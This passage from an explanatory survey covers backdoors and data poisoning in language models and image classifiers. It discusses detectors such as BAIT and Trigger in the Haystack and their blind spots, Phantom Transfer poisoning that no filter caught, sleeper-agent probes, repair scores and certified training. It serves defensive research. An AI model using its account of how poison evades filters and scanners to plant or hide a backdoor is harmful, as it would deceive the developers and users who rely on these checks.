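For question-answering models, this made little difference, and the detectors' AUC typically fell by less than 0.05. The original triggers had success scores above 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, while most of the weaker ones scored between 0.1 and 0.4.

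The language-model results were much worse. Although four teams had perfect scores on the original test, performance varied widely on 12 models whose triggers all worked less than 95% of the time, and in the worst case was about as good as guessing. Twelve models are too few for precise conclusions, but a trigger that works slightly less than 95% of the time is still dangerous.

*EntropyScan* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that process both pictures and text. Its detector was tested against one attack at eight poisoning rates, from 0.14% to 5.71% of the training examples, and worked well when the backdoor's success rate was high.

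### Scanning language models

Reese and colleagues call the older detection methods obsolete for today's large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. The April 2024 round, whose perfect scores seem to conflict with this, had only 12 test models. A detector that is wrong about one model in ten would still get all 12 right 28% of the time. The triggers and the attacker's chosen answers in that round were also fixed strings of text, which are easier to find.

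BAIT, one of the winning methods, looks for the attacker's answer instead of the trigger. A model trained to give a fixed answer tends to complete it once given the first word, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of a reply to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues with the same text, at high probability, each time. In a wider test on 125 models, its average AUC was 0.98. The method depends on the answer being fixed, and a backdoor that inserts different flaws into different programs has no fixed answer.

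Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, relies on language models' tendency to memorise some of their training text. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of poisoned examples, collects recurring strings, and ranks them by their effect on the model's output and attention. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the harmful behaviour, or to retrain the model.

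The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though 13 is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as about 20%. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner also recovered a working trigger from most of the six models with a backdoor that produced insecure code.

The method should fail if the model doesn't reproduce its poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of this premise on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive tone about Harry Potter rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The test covered only the scanner's first step. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites other triggers that are not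 a single string, such as several short strings spread over a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model.

A defender can also monitor a model's internal activity while it runs. In controlled tests on sleeper-agent models, simple classifiers called linear probes detected, with an AUC above 0.99, when a model was about to misbehave. Some were trained on general pairs of contrasting statements with no information about the trigger. But a probe can detect the backdoor only when the trigger is present, so it complements a search before release.

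### Poison that data filters miss

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (*Phantom Transfer*, 2026) tested whether filtering the data is enough to protect a language model. They gave one model, the teacher, a hidden instruction to favour a particular subject, such as the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to 52,000 ordinary requests. They then deleted every answer in which a word-list search or another language model found any sign of the subject. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching concise writing.

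Models fine-tuned on it still came to favour the subject. The researchers measured this by asking each model to name its favourite, using 50 different wordings of the question. The attack worked in nearly all combinations of teacher, student and subject, although its strength varied widely. In one set of tests, the student Qwen3-14B named Ronald Reagan 96% of the time but Catholicism only 12%, compared with zero for models trained on clean data. The researchers could also turn the preference into a backdoor by tying it to a password.

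None of the 11 filters tested, including spectral signatures, reliably stopped the attack. In other tests, a language model checked the data after receiving a full description of the attack and its target, or rewrote every answer in new words. A classifier trained on poisoned examples could tell which of five datasets an answer came from only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The bias seems to lie in many small choices spread over the whole dataset, so no single answer reveals it. Requests with many possible answers, such as those for a story, transmitted the bias much better than requests with only a few.

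The attack needs far more control over the data than most of the backdoors described earlier. Draganov and colleagues poisoned the whole dataset in their main experiments. When they mixed in clean examples, the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples, so 2,000 out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite in their experiments, where the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share. Phantom Transfer is therefore mainly a danger to developers who take an entire fine-tuning dataset from one supplier or have another model write it.

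Questioning the finished model sometimes revealed the bias, but this worked less well when a password controlled the bias. A scanner that looks for triggers may not help when the bias has no trigger. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports that one such scanner flagged none of 18 models that had biases but no explicit trigger, although the text it extracted from each model contained fragments of the biased content. The same scanner ranked the true trigger first on a publicly released model with an ordinary backdoor.

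### Removing a backdoor once someone has found it

A company may not want to throw away an expensive model because it has a backdoor. TrojAI measured attempts to repair models by a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (fall in attack success rate / original attack success rate) × (accuracy afterwards / original accuracy)

A perfect repair scores 1. For clean models, which the teams also had to process, the first factor counts as 1.

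Image classifiers proved easier to protect. One team built a network that compares a picture's internal features with those of 300 reference pictures and corrects the features if they look wrong. The team trained this network on 288 other models, half of them with known backdoors. The correction leaves the backdoor in the model but blocks its effect during use. With the network in place, the attack worked about 7% of the time, and fidelity was 0.97 (0.94 in another passage of the same chapter).

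The results for language models were poor. In a published snapshot of the leaderboard, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and the attacks still worked 66% of the time. Judging from the published averages, 9 of the 21 models were clean and the attacks had originally worked about 80% of the time, so a team that changed nothing would have scored about 0.43. Another entry cut the success rate to 41%, but the models' scores on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell to 25%, about the same as guessing. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet be certain they have completely removed a backdoor without damaging the model.

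A defender who knows the trigger still may not know what to remove. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also set off the backdoors it examined, so blocking only the original word is not enough. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes experiments on models that switched from English to French or German. Some internal features revealed the trigger almost perfectly, but changing them did not necessarily stop the switch, while suppressing certain other features did.

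### Keeping poison out

Since neither detection nor removal is reliable, developers also try to prevent poisoning. They can keep provenance records of where each example and set of weights came from and who has changed them. Such records let a developer withdraw one supplier's data after a problem is discovered, even if the examples look normal. They don't show that a supplier is honest. The weights also need protection after training. Reese and colleagues cite security researchers who found flaws in the model-hosting service Hugging Face that gave them access to other customers' private models.

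Bursztein recommends limiting how much data any one person or source can add to a spam filter. Such limits should work well against attacks that need a large share of the training data, such as Phantom Transfer. They help less against a backdoor that needs only 250 documents, because an attacker could spread those over many accounts.

Certified training offers a mathematical guarantee. In a method that Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi published in 2020, the developer divides the training examples into k separate groups by a fixed rule, trains one classifier on each, and takes a majority vote. Adding or removing one example affects only one group, so it can change only one vote. If the winning answer is ahead of every other by a margin of g votes, an attacker who adds or removes r examples cannot change the result as long as

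2 × r < g

The factor of 2 is needed because one changed vote can lower the winner's count by one and raise its rival's by one. With 30 votes for "stop" and 12 for "speed limit", the answer is safe against any 8 poisoned examples, whatever the trigger looks like.

Voting lowers accuracy because each classifier learns from only a fraction of the data. With CIFAR-10 divided into 50 groups, the vote was right on about 70% of clean pictures, while ordinary networks exceed 90%. For half of the test pictures, the guarantee covered at least nine added or removed training examples. For those pictures, that would stop an attacker who adds a single poisoned example, but most of the CIFAR-10 attacks described earlier used more than nine.
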